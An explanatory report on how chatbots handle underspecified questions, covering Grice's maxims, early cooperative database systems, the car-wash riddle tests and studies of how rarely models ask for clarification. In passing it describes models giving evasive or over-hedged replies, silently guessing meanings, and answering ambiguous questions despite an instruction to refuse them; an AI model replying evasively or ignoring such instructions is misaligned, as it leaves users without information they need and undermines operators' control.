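# Literal and Evasive Chatbot Answers to Underspecified Questions, and the Filters That Make Questions Precise

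## What is an underspecified question, and what counts as a literal or evasive answer?

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to what people type or say. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. An underspecified question is one whose words and available context leave open which of several answers the asker wants. People often ask chatbots such questions, and a chatbot can easily give a true but unhelpful answer. Builders of database systems were already working on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when people first queried stored records in plain English. Users can help by adding detail, but part of the remedy lies with the operator, the organisation that sets up and runs a chatbot for its own users.

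Consider an invented case. A town council runs a chatbot on its website, and a resident types "When do I need to renew?" The council issues three things that run out. Parking permits all lapse on 31 March, library cards last three years from the day of issue, and taxi licences last one year from the day the council grants them. The resident has not said which of these is at issue, and the chatbot has no other way of knowing. Here are six replies it could give, with a name for each:

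- Literal answer: "You need to renew before it expires."
- Evasive answer: "Renewal dates vary."
- Silent guess: "You need to renew by 31 March."
- Stated assumption: "If you mean your parking permit, you need to renew by 31 March."
- Clarifying question: "Do you want to renew a parking permit, a library card or a taxi licence?"
- Abstention: "I can't give you a date, because I don't know what you are renewing."

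A literal answer correctly answers the question as worded but does not serve the asker's purpose. "Before it expires" is true of the permit, the card and the licence, and the resident already knew that much. Even a clear question can get a literal answer. Moyer and Degen, in *Who thinks wh-questions are exhaustive?*, recall the philosopher John Searle's example of a dinner guest who asks "Can you reach the salt?" and has no use for a "yes". They also describe a 1979 survey in which the psychologist Herbert Clark asked liquor merchants whether a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5. Merchants who had first heard "I want to buy some bourbon" were more likely to give the exact price, while those who had heard "I've got $5 to spend" were more likely to give a plain yes or no. Whether a bare "yes" is enough therefore depends on why the person is asking.

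An answer is evasive when the chatbot avoids saying anything the asker could use, though it could have said more. "Renewal dates vary" is evasive because the council's website lists all three renewal rules and the answer includes none of them.

A reading is one of the specific questions that an underspecified question could stand for. A silent guess answers one reading without indicating that there are others. Huang (2025) gives a real example in *Who won the last elections?*, a master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam. When asked "When did we become a unified country?", Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct answered about the United States. Anyone from elsewhere would spot the mistake, but Huang points out that a user who knows little about a topic may not notice that there was a choice of readings, and may rely on the answer. A stated assumption gives the same date as the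 silent guess but also states which reading it belongs to, so a library card holder can see that the date is for somebody else.

A chatbot asks a clarifying question to find out which reading the user meant. It abstains when it declines to answer because the information needed for a sound answer is missing. A chatbot that has only three short rules to choose from could fairly be expected to list them, but a resident who gets an abstention still learns what information to supply, unlike one who is told "Renewal dates vary."

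### What is missing from the question

A long tradition in the study of meaning ties a question to its possible answers. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* calls several such accounts, from Hamblin's in 1973 to Belnap's in 1982, answer-set theories. Wiśniewski, who also pairs questions with possible answers, warns against confusing answers with replies. "Renewal dates vary" is certainly a reply, but it is probably not an answer.

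On this view, a question is a request to choose among possible answers, and it is underspecified when it leaves out something needed to make the choice. For "When does a town parking permit lapse?", the possible answers are dates, and the facts about the council's permits determine which one is right. For "When do I need to renew?", someone who knew every fact about the council would still need to know something about the resident, because 31 March is right for the permit and wrong for the library card.

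Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, define underspecified questions as those whose interpretation nobody can uniquely determine without additional context. Huang's thesis gives a two-part definition, which says that the words allow several interpretations and that settling on one takes outside knowledge that a chatbot typically lacks. The second part makes underspecification depend on who is listening. A resident who asks "When do I need to renew?" at the library desk, card in hand, has asked a complete question. A chatbot can interpret the same question almost as easily if it knows from the resident's account that they hold a parking permit and nothing else. Huang notes that chatbots do have some context, such as the date, a location worked out from the user's internet address, and earlier messages. People talking to each other have far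 more, and they constantly leave things out to save effort. Huang regards this as a feature of efficient communication, but it causes problems when the listener does not share the speaker's situation.

Almost any question can be read in more than one way, so calling a question underspecified requires a threshold. Huang and colleagues give an example from AmbigNQ, a dataset of questions typed into Google search, for which paid annotators looked up every plausible answer in Wikipedia. The annotators found two answers to "When did the apple tv 4k come out?", because Apple announced the device on 12 September 2017 and released it on 22 September. Most people who ask want the release date, and few would think their question unclear. Huang and colleagues found that the annotators differed widely over where the threshold lies, and declined to use the dataset's labels without checking them by hand.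 No definition removes this problem entirely, but a sensible working rule is to count two readings as distinct when a real asker might want either and the answer to one would mislead somebody who wanted the other.

### Four ways to fall short

Huang and colleagues, who also measured how much such questions reduce accuracy, sort them into four types. The types come from the thesis, where Huang began with categories from linguistics, compared them with questions from four existing datasets, and merged or dropped categories until the list fitted the questions. Huang dropped grammatical ambiguity at this stage because it hardly ever appeared in the data, although examples such as "I saw a man with a telescope" are common in textbooks.

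The simplest type of underspecified question lacks a necessary component. A user who asks "Ok Google, what's the capital?" has not said which place they mean, and one who asks "When do I need to renew?" has not said what they need to renew.

Sometimes a question has every component, but a word or name in it could refer to more than one thing. "When was the last time the Giants went to the playoffs?" could be about the football team or the baseball team. There are only a few distinct readings here, so a chatbot can list them.

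The third type, an undetermined perspective or granularity, is harder to see. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with a question about when the First World War broke out, which could refer to the political or the military outbreak. "Broke out" has one general meaning that people can apply from more than one angle, unlike "bank", which has two unrelated meanings. Huang connects this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Charles Travis, in which the owner of a red-leaved Japanese maple paints its leaves green. When she says the leaves are green, her statement is true if she is talking to a visitor but false if she is talking to a botanist friend who needs naturally green leaves. The council question is also slightly underspecified in this way, because the date by which one "needs" to renew could be the day the permit lapses or the last day on which the council can process a form in time.

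Lastly, a question can lack a standard or preference, as in "Recommend the best smartwatches available in 2023." The user might mean best for battery life, for price or for swimmers. These readings overlap and there may be no end to them, so a chatbot cannot list them all as options.

The types can overlap. Huang accepts this because the list is meant to help a language model recognise underspecified questions, and the exact label matters little for that purpose. The question in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper, "Who is the richest club in the championship?", falls under two types because it leaves open which championship is meant and what "richest" means. It also gives no date.

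A question can also leave open how many answers the asker wants, which none of the four types quite covers. Moyer and Degen give the example "Where can I get coffee?" A tourist who wants a morning coffee needs one nearby café, while a food journalist writing about the local café culture needs all of them. Each word means the same thing in both cases, but one nearby café would be a poor answer for the journalist.

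Many linguists had assumed that people normally take a question of this kind as a request for the full list. Moyer and Degen tested this on 995 questions from a collection of recorded conversations. They showed 660 people the questions with the ten preceding lines of dialogue and had them rate whether the speaker wanted to know "a" thing, "every" thing or "the" thing. Raters leaned towards the full list only for questions with "what", and leaned neither way for "where" and "who". Overall they favoured "the", so they mostly supposed there was a single answer. This preference was very strong for "when". If users bring the same expectation to a chatbot, a resident who asks when to renew expects one date, and a date the chatbot guessed without saying so will look like the answer they expected. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because only about fifteen of the 995 questions began with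 "when" and all of them came from conversations between people.

### Grice's maxims

"Before it expires" and "renewal dates vary" strike us as bad replies even though both are true. The usual explanation comes from Paul Grice, a British philosopher of language who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), its core is a cooperative principle, under which a speaker should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice spelled this out in four groups of maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Quality means trying to say what is true, which rules out making claims with too little evidence. Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear.

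Listeners use these maxims to infer things a speaker hasn't said. In Grice's example, one person says they are low on petrol and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be pointless if the station were closed, so the first person infers that it is open. Grice called such an inference a conversational implicature. A speaker can cancel it without contradiction, for instance by adding "but I don't know whether it is open".

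The literal answer is true, relevant and clear, but it breaks the maxim of Quantity because it tells the resident less than they need. The evasive answer breaks Quantity too, and is also likely to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the maxims can conflict, so a speaker may have to choose between saying less than the listener wants and saying something without enough evidence. A listener who gets too little information from a cooperative speaker will therefore tend to assume that the speaker lacked the evidence to say more. The resident who reads "Renewal dates vary" is likely to conclude, wrongly, that the council has no date to give them.

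The silent guess breaks the maxim of Quality. Parking permits may lapse on 31 March, but the chatbot lacks adequate evidence that this is the resident's deadline. If the guess is wrong, the reply is also irrelevant. The reply also carries the implicature that the question had only one answer. A stated assumption differs from a silent guess only in adding words such as "if you mean your parking permit", which cancel that implicature.

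Grice had in mind people who share a goal and know that they share it. A chatbot may not have goals in that sense, but the argument still holds as long as the user reads its reply as they would read one from a cooperative clerk.

### Questions that fail for other reasons

A question can be faulty without being underspecified. Suppose the resident asks "When do I need to renew my dog licence?" and the town does not license dogs. The question has only one reading, but it rests on a false presupposition, something the asker wrongly takes for granted, and the right response is to correct it. Huang reports that CoCoNot, a dataset by Brahman and colleagues of requests that a chatbot should not simply go along with, keeps such questions in a separate category from underspecified ones.

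Hard questions differ from underspecified ones. "How many taxi licences has the council renewed since 1950?" is clear, but answering it might take an archivist a week. A chatbot may also be unable to answer a clear, easy question because it lacks the information. For example, it cannot say when parking permits expire if that fact was in neither its training text nor the documents the council gave it.

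One can usually tell these cases apart by completing the question and asking again. If the completed version of "When do I need to renew my parking permit?" gets the right date, the problem was the missing detail; otherwise, something else was wrong. Huang and colleagues built an experiment on this idea to separate missing context from missing knowledge. Their own material shows how easily the two are confused. They used a language model to pick out the underspecified questions, and one of its picks asks about the vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The model's stated reason was that historians dispute what Franz Liszt's father died of. That dispute is about a fact, not about what the asker wants to know, so by the definition above the question is hard rather than underspecified.

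The word "underspecification" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning. D'Amour and colleagues used it in 2020 to describe a training procedure that does not determine which of several possible models it will produce.

### When is "It depends" an honest answer?

"It depends" is the hardest reply to classify because it is often true, but people also say it to avoid answering.

CoCoNot contains the question "what grade is a 6 year old" and a sample reply by the language model GPT-4, which Huang reproduces. According to the reply, the grade depends on the country's school system, the child's date of birth, and when the child started school, but in the United States the child would typically be in kindergarten or first grade. This is a longer way of saying "it depends", but it is not evasive. If the reply were only "A 6-year-old child could be in various grades", it would be evasive,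 though still true.

An honest answer states what it depends on and, if the chatbot has them, gives the answers for each case. The council's chatbot could reply, "It depends on what you are renewing. Parking permits lapse on 31 March, library cards after three years, and taxi licences after one." This answers the question for every resident who might have asked it. The first sentence alone falls between a full answer and an evasive one. It works as a clarifying question for residents who take the hint, but it leaves out three facts that would have fitted in a line.

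Naming more factors does not always make a reply more honest. Herlihy and colleagues, cited by Huang, warn that chatbots may respond to underspecified questions with long outputs that hedge against every possibility. A reply that lists a dozen considerations breaks the other half of the maxim of Quantity and may help the user no more than a bare "It depends." For questions like the one about smartwatches, which have endless possible standards, the chatbot has to choose which to mention. The notes in Qian and colleagues' dataset of vague requests, IN3, could guide this choice because they rank missing details by importance. For a request to find the best tools for online video conferencing, the criteria for "best" get a 3, while the intended use and preferred platforms each get a 2, so an honest "it depends" would begin with the criteria.

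Whether a reply is evasive depends as much on what the chatbot could have said as on what it did say, whether the reply is thin because of the model's training or an operator's caution. Suppose a taxi driver asks when to renew and gets the reply "It depends on when the council granted your licence." If the council never gave the chatbot the one-year rule, it can't honestly be more specific, though it would do better to add that it doesn't have the rule. If the rule is in its documents, the same reply is evasive. Neither the driver nor anyone reading the transcript can tell which is the case without knowing what information the chatbot had.

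## How can a correct answer miss the point of a question?

Programs that answered English questions from a database were already giving correct but unhelpful answers in the 1970s. Jerrold Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) includes an invented exchange with a typical one. A user asks which students got an F in CIS500, a university course, in spring 1977. The program prints "Nil", meaning it found nobody. The user asks whether anyone failed the course that term, and the program answers "No". When the user asks how many people passed, it answers "Zero". Finally, the user asks whether the university ran CIS500 that term, and the program answers "No" again. All four answers are true, but a helpful clerk would have said at the start that the course wasn't run that term.

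Kaplan used the term "stonewalling" for limited, precise replies that ignore the asker's wider goals and beliefs. He blamed designers who treated English as just another query language and so assumed that a correct direct answer was always cooperative. But people who can type plain English into a machine will expect it to follow the ordinary conventions of conversation, including Grice's maxims.

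### How CO-OP found the mistaken belief

People usually ask a question only when they think more than one answer is possible, so a question reveals some of what the asker believes. Every possible answer to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" implies that John has a weekly lesson, which makes the lesson a presupposition of the question. Kaplan defined a wider category, the presumption, as anything implied by all, or all but one, of the direct answers. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took the exams, because "yes" implies it, although "no" does not. Someone who knew that Sandy hadn't taken them would already know the answer and have no reason to ask. If Sandy didn't take the exams, a bare "no" is true, but it leaves the asker's mistake uncorrected and seems to confirm it.

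Kaplan built a query system called CO-OP to correct such mistakes, and it worked out the presumptions from the structure of the question alone. His own example is "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?", which CO-OP handles like this:

1. The program turns the question into a chain of four linked sets: students, F grades, courses and Linguistics. Each link is a condition, for instance that the students got the grades.
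2. It runs the whole chain as a search. If the search finds anyone, the program prints the list and stops.
3. If the search finds nobody, the program runs every connected piece of the chain as a search of its own. There are nine pieces, from single sets such as "students" to runs of three such as "Fs in Linguistics courses".
4. Among the pieces that come back empty, it picks the smallest.
5. It reports that piece instead of printing "None".

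Suppose the database contains no linguistics courses. The searches for courses and for Linguistics each succeed, but searching for both together returns nothing, as does searching for any longer piece that includes both. The program therefore prints "I don't know of any linguistics courses." The user can still infer that no student got an F in one, so the correction conveys everything "None" would have.

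The method added no time to a query that succeeded at the first attempt, and its checks reused the existing search machinery. CO-OP needed only the database and a dictionary linking words to its contents, with no special knowledge of universities or exams, so Kaplan could move it to a new database without changing the procedure. He tried it on the records of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, playing the part of a department head looking for research money. When he asked who sponsored active projects in mass storage, CO-OP replied that it knew of no projects in mass storage. Later he asked what Nasa Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods. Nasa sponsored nothing in that area, but CO-OP found no mistaken presumption in the question, so it gave the negative answer and offered a list of everything else that Nasa sponsored.

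CO-OP's main limit is that it starts checking only when a search comes back empty. It would do well with the resident who asks about a dog licence in a town that has none. But it would not check "When do I need to renew?", because the council's database is full of renewal dates and the search would succeed. Something similar happened in Kaplan's session when the department head asked for "the contact" at Nasa Headquarters. Each project had a different contact, and CO-OP listed them all without noting that the question assumed there was only one.

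### Blocking the conclusions an answer invites

A true answer can also mislead someone who held no mistaken belief when they asked. *Preventing False Inferences* (Joshi, Webber and Weischedel, 1984) builds on Joshi's earlier revision of Grice's maxim of Quality, the rule that speakers should be truthful. Under the revised maxim, if a speaker's words might imply something the speaker believes is false, the speaker should add whatever is needed to keep the hearer from concluding it.

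Joshi and colleagues give the example of a student who asks near the end of term, "Can I drop CIS577?" The deadline has passed, so "No" is correct. But students expect an adviser to address the problem behind the question, so a student told only "No" will probably conclude that there is no way out. If the adviser knows of one, the better answer is that the student can't drop the course but can take an incomplete and ask for more time. Joshi and colleagues also consider other cases. If dropping the course would work but another step would work better, the adviser should say yes but suggest the better step. If nothing will help, the adviser should say that too, because a bare "No" doesn't make clear whether there are other options.

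Default assumptions cause the same trouble. Suppose someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. Sam is, but doesn't have tenure. Most associate professors do, so "Yes" alone will lead the asker to assume that Sam does too. In the council's case, a taxi driver might ask, "Do I have to renew by 31 March?" That date applies only to parking permits, so "No" is true, but a driver who hears nothing more may conclude that there is no deadline.

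Taken literally, the revised maxim would require a speaker to anticipate every conclusion that anyone might draw. Joshi and colleagues kept the work manageable by limiting the duty to false conclusions that the system can detect from the facts it has already looked up to answer the question. In the CIS577 example, they assume the system has already inferred that the student is doing badly and wants a better result. They describe making that inference as a difficult task that other researchers were studying.

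### Relaxing a query that fails

When nothing matches a query, a program can also loosen the query and search again, which researchers call relaxation. *Cooperative Answers in Database Systems*, by Gaasterland, Godfrey and colleagues, had described three ways to do this by the early 1990s.

- Replace a relation with a broader one. If the database has no way to mail an invitation to 34 Cherry Lane, the program can look for any way to communicate with whoever lives there.
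- Replace a named thing with a broader class, for example one Washington airport with any airport near Washington.
- Stop requiring that one item meet two conditions at once. If the council has no car park that is both free on Sundays and next to the library, the program can list the free ones and the nearby ones separately.

Relaxing a query requires some idea of what the user would accept as a substitute, and CARMIN, the system built by Gaasterland and colleagues, let users state this in advance. A traveller who refuses to pass through Kennedy airport could record that, and a search for flights from Washington to Paris would then leave out the connection there. Such preferences can have effects the user doesn't foresee. Gaasterland and colleagues imagine someone who has ruled out United flights of more than an hour and then asks which flights serve breakfast. In their database, a flight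 serves breakfast only if it leaves before nine and lands after ten. Every breakfast flight therefore lasts more than an hour, and the user's preference removes all of United's. A list without United would be correct but puzzling, so CARMIN added the rule about breakfast to its reply.

The number of possible relaxations grows quickly. Corella and Lewison explain in *A Brief Overview of Cooperative Answering* (2009) that a query of N search terms has 2^N − 2 shorter versions, or 14 for four terms and 1,022 for ten. Finding all the largest versions that succeed is intractable in general, but a program can find a fixed number of them in reasonable time. Corella and Lewison, who had an interest in promoting a search engine with this feature, also report that no commercial database gave cooperative answers in 1997, which they attribute to poor transfer from universities to industry. They add that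 relaxation helps even when the user has no mistaken belief to correct, such as when someone searches a library catalogue by typing terms into boxes.

By then researchers had identified several separate helpful behaviours. Cheikes and Webber's 1989 paper *Elements of a Computational Model of Cooperative Response Generation* looked at how people chose among them, using emails in which computing staff at Berkeley helped users. One user asked whether there was a network link to a machine called ucb-euler, because he wanted to send mail there. The consultant could have said yes, counted the links or described them. Instead, she gave him the mail command to type and left him to infer that a link existed. Cheikes and Webber concluded that a program should first collect the useful things it could say and then choose among them, since saying them all would make the reply too long.

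Cheikes (1992) argued in *Planning Responses From High-Level Goals* that researchers in the field had identified patterns of helpful behaviour and written programs to reproduce them without asking what makes a person helpful. In his view, such systems could repeat fixed patterns but could not reason their way to a helpful answer in a situation no one had foreseen.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

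Language models learn helpful patterns from huge numbers of human conversations, without anyone programming in each one. A riddle posted on social media in February 2026 cast doubt on whether those patterns include answering the purpose behind a question. The asker wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

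Walking is a good way for a person to travel 50 metres, but it leaves the car at home. The asker stated the purpose, so this question is not underspecified in the way that "When do I need to renew?" is. It omits only the commonly known fact that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. The models compared walking with driving, as a stonewalling database would have done, without taking the asker's goal into account. One of them, quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, recommended driving only "if you're already in the car and it's unsafe to walk".

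Opper, a company that provides access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason, with no other instructions (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, eleven models answered correctly on a single attempt, and only five did so in all ten repeated runs. The same summary says that 71.5% of the 10,000 people who answered the question chose to drive, so more than a quarter got it wrong, though some of them may have clicked without reading carefully.

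Two models from the company Perplexity gave the right answer, "drive", but for reasons unrelated to washing a car. Their reasoning was that walking burns calories, those calories have to be replaced with food, and producing that food pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. The Romanian news agency Mediafax singled out both models in *Testul de logică pe care-l pică aproape toate modelele de Inteligență Artificială*.

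### Do models answer the purpose or the cue?

Researchers have long tested whether programs can supply facts that a text leaves out. Li and colleagues place their work in this tradition, along with the 2012 Winograd schema challenge, which used sentences with a pronoun that only background knowledge can resolve. They add a control to distinguish two reasons a model may answer "drive". It may do so because the car must be there, or because it tends to choose the more cautious option whatever the situation. In the control, the asker is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, so a model that attends to the purpose should switch to "walk".

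In their first experiment they used seven models whose developers have published the internal parameters, so that the probability of each answer can be read off exactly. For a car wash at distance d, they computed a score

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is above zero when the model favours walking. They varied d from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If the need for the car settled the matter, the car-wash score would be below zero at every distance. Instead it rose and fell with distance much as the coffee-shop score did:

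s(d, car wash) ≈ s(d, coffee shop) + δ.

The shift δ was roughly constant for each model and ranged from −2.0 to −10.1. A shift of −2 cuts the odds of "walk" to about a seventh, so the need to bring the car does affect the answer, but often not enough to outweigh a short distance. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance. Its scores followed the same curve, but it got the car wash right because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee was ten metres away.

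For models whose text output is all that researchers can see, Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100, a test of 100 pairs of everyday questions. The questions in each pair differ by a word or two. For example, one might involve a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the other a lamp. An unstated constraint makes the more cautious option correct in one version, and removing that constraint makes the easier option correct in the other. Human raters checked every pair. The last column of the table is the difference between the two rates before it, and a model that always chose the cautious option would score zero there.

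| | Cautious option when needed | Cautious option when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The models, in versions available in July 2026, did much better than the fame of the car-wash question suggests. All ten in the full test took the constraint into account most of the time, and the best matched the raters, although the raters' score is inflated because the same ratings decided which pairs went into the test. The models did worst on questions like the car-wash one, where something has to be at the destination. They chose correctly on 73% of these on average, against 92% or more for every other type of constraint, and GPT-5.4 chose correctly on only 47%. When a user asked whether to walk across the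 street to have new tyres put on their car, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

The original riddle is now weak evidence about newer models. On another Opper page, the models do choose to take the car, but Sonar Pro's explanation mentions the "AI car wash test". Variants such as the tyre question are better evidence because a model is less likely to have encountered them.

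Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) set models a harsher test in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. Each of its 1,145 items asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and includes numbers that invite a calculation. The right response, as Kaplan wanted from CO-OP, is to correct what the question takes for granted. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of the items, while eight models stayed below 30%. Because Wu and colleagues built the set from questions that a strong model got wrong, these figures show that models can fail in this way but don't measure how often they do so in ordinary use.

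Their more useful finding is that a model can see the problem and still help. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, pointed out the impossibility and then helped anyway in 44.0% of the items, and it refused in only 27.1%. Wu and colleagues took cases of this kind from four models and asked about the fact alone, without the original task. More than 90% of the answers were correct, and they conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to apply it. This is persuasive for these cases, but the models had already mentioned the problem in every one of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they also had the knowledge in the many items where they never noticed anything wrong.

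If a model already has the relevant knowledge, an instruction might get the model to use it. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model never answered correctly when given only the question. Telling it to set out the situation and the task before answering raised its success rate to 85%, whereas supplying facts about the car and where it was parked raised it to only 30%. A follow-up on the next version of the model, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), reports 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same instruction on its own. When the instruction was placed inside a long prompt of the kind businesses use, the model got none right out of 20 with one such prompt and six with another.

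All of that rests on a single question whose answer is always "drive". Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models with their paired questions, and only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved the difference score, by about 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering made it choose the cautious option more often when caution was unnecessary. Wu and colleagues also got large gains from telling models to check whether a task is feasible, but all their items are impossible, so a model that had only become more likely to refuse would have scored just as well.

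### Is it presumptuous to guess at a purpose?

Sometimes people want exactly what they asked for. A resident filling in a form may ask "Do parking permits lapse on 31 March?" and need only a "yes". Someone counting failed students for a report needs the number, even if it is zero. A program that instead answers a question they supposedly should have asked is a nuisance, and a wrong guess replaces a correct answer with an irrelevant one.

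People also misread questions. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, collected 500 exchanges from a Reddit forum in which the original asker had replied to an answer. One person asked why the TI-84, a school calculator, was still "so huge" when a phone could do so much more. Somebody explained why schools like it, but the asker had meant its physical size. Another person asked whether chiropractors count as doctors and got an answer about training and titles, but wanted to know whether they can prescribe medicine. Srikanth and colleagues chose 400 of the exchanges because the asker seemed dissatisfied, so the collection can't show how common such misreadings are. They also found that people tended to settle on one interpretation and clear up any misunderstanding afterwards, while language models addressed many interpretations in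 one reply.

The paired tests suggest that language models assume too much as well as too little. When Li and colleagues removed the constraint, GPT-5.4 still chose the cautious option 31% of the time, as though someone buying a gift card also wanted the car washed. Training or instructing a model to look harder for hidden purposes could make this error more common.

So the objection applies mostly to replies that replace the answer with a guess. The database researchers generally added information to the answer. The report writer who reads "I don't know of any linguistics courses" still learns that the number is zero, and the student who hears "No, but you can take an incomplete" gets the answer in the first word. The resident with the form loses a second or two reading an unneeded clause, but the taxi driver who hears only "No" could miss a deadline. This favours adding the clause, as long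 as it is short and the program has some reason to think it relevant.

The car-wash question is harder because a reply must recommend either walking or driving. But a model can still state what its advice depends on. One reply on the Opper page recommends driving and adds that walking would make sense only if someone else were bringing the car or the asker did not need it there. Someone going to buy a gift card could tell from this that the advice to drive did not apply to them.

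## Why do language models guess a meaning instead of asking?

Language models rarely ask users which meaning they intended when a question is underspecified. Su and Cardie (2026) argue in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models often notice the problem and answer anyway. The models they tested picked out many ambiguous questions (the paper's term for underspecified ones) when told to look for them, but answered the same questions without comment when given no such instruction. The evidence that models notice the problem is much weaker than the strong evidence that they don't ask.

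### How often do models ask?

Su and Cardie drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, the collection of Google searches that includes the Apple TV question (the dataset also goes by the name AmbigNQ). Annotators had labelled 575 of the questions ambiguous and 425 clear. They had also rewritten the ambiguous ones as 2,460 specific questions, about four for each original. Su and Cardie put this material to six models from OpenAI, two Claude models from Anthropic and two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in three steps:

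1. Each model answered the questions, once with nothing else to go on and once with retrieved context, in this case passages from Wikipedia.
2. Each model saw the questions again and had to say whether each one was ambiguous, explain why, and list the possible readings.
3. Another model, GPT-5-nano, went through the replies from the first step and marked whether each one contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal. A reply could contain more than one of these.

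Without retrieved context, Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but on only 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. Seven of the ten models asked on fewer than 1%. Seven also answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, which answered the fewest, still answered 86%. On average, refusals were even rarer than clarifying questions. Haiku didn't ask more often when questions were ambiguous, since it also asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear ones. Claude Sonnet was more selective, asking on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions and 0.2% of the clear ones.

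Su and Cardie obtained these rates after telling the models to answer the questions directly, which may have discouraged them from asking. GPT-5-nano's labels for the replies are also inconsistent. It found an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and a refusal in none, so it should have labeled about 99% as only an answer, but it labeled 91.7% that way. Even if all the replies in that gap contained a clarifying question that GPT-5-nano missed, GPT-4.1 would still have answered more than nine in ten ambiguous questions without asking.

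### Do the models know that a question is ambiguous?

In the second step, eight of the ten models labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. That sounds like knowledge, but a model that called every question ambiguous would get 100%. The clear questions have to count as well, and the simplest way to include them is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of ambiguous questions labelled ambiguous + share of clear questions labelled clear) / 2

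GPT-4o correctly labelled 80.3% of the ambiguous questions and 38.1% of the clear ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 59.2%. Tossing a coin would score 50% on average, and so would using the same label every time. The table gives the balanced accuracy of all ten models, calculated from Su and Cardie's results without retrieved context.

| | Ambiguous questions labelled correctly | Clear questions labelled correctly | Balanced accuracy | Asked the user, on ambiguous questions |
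|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 55% | 70% | 62% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 48% | 62% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61% | 59% | 60% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 38% | 59% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 60% | 51% | 56% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 94% | 55% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 69% | 38% | 54% | 4.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 40% | 52% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 37% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 32% | 51% | 1.9% |

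The average is about 56%. Random guessing on this many questions would usually score within about three points of 50%, and three of the models did no better than that. Most of the high scores in the first column come from a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they are. GPT-4o called 65% of the specific rewrites ambiguous, although the annotators had written each of them to have a single reading.

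Su and Cardie also compared the models' reasons with people's for questions that a model had correctly labelled ambiguous. The models too often cited a name shared by several people or things, as in "Who is Ben Stone?" They too rarely cited scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could be answered with a continent, a front or a single battle. So a model that labelled a question correctly hadn't always found the same problem a person would.

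The 56% score may somewhat understate how well the models recognise ambiguity. Huang and colleagues found that AmbigNQ's annotators disagreed about where ambiguity begins, and unreliable labels pull scores towards 50%. Su and Cardie's instructions also defined ambiguity broadly, which may have led the models to overuse the label. Still, a model that asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous would be tiresome to use. GPT-4o would have asked for it on about 460 ambiguous questions and about 260 clear ones.

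The claim that models don't act on their own judgements has better support. In runs labelled "refuse if ambiguous" in one of Su and Cardie's tables, GPT-4o still answered 53.6% of the ambiguous questions correctly. When asked to judge, it calls 80% of these questions ambiguous, so if it had refused those, it could have got no more than about 20% right. If the label means what it appears to mean, GPT-4o was told to refuse ambiguous questions but still answered some that it would have called ambiguous if asked.

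### Do newer models ask more?

The models in this study are old. Newer models had overtaken GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 long before Su and Cardie published in May 2026. They call the two Claude models version 3.5 in most places, but one table lists the 4.5 versions from autumn 2025. Even those were a year old by October 2026. Nobody seems to have published the same measurement for models released in 2026, and the results on everyday questions like the car-wash riddle show how quickly such figures can become outdated.

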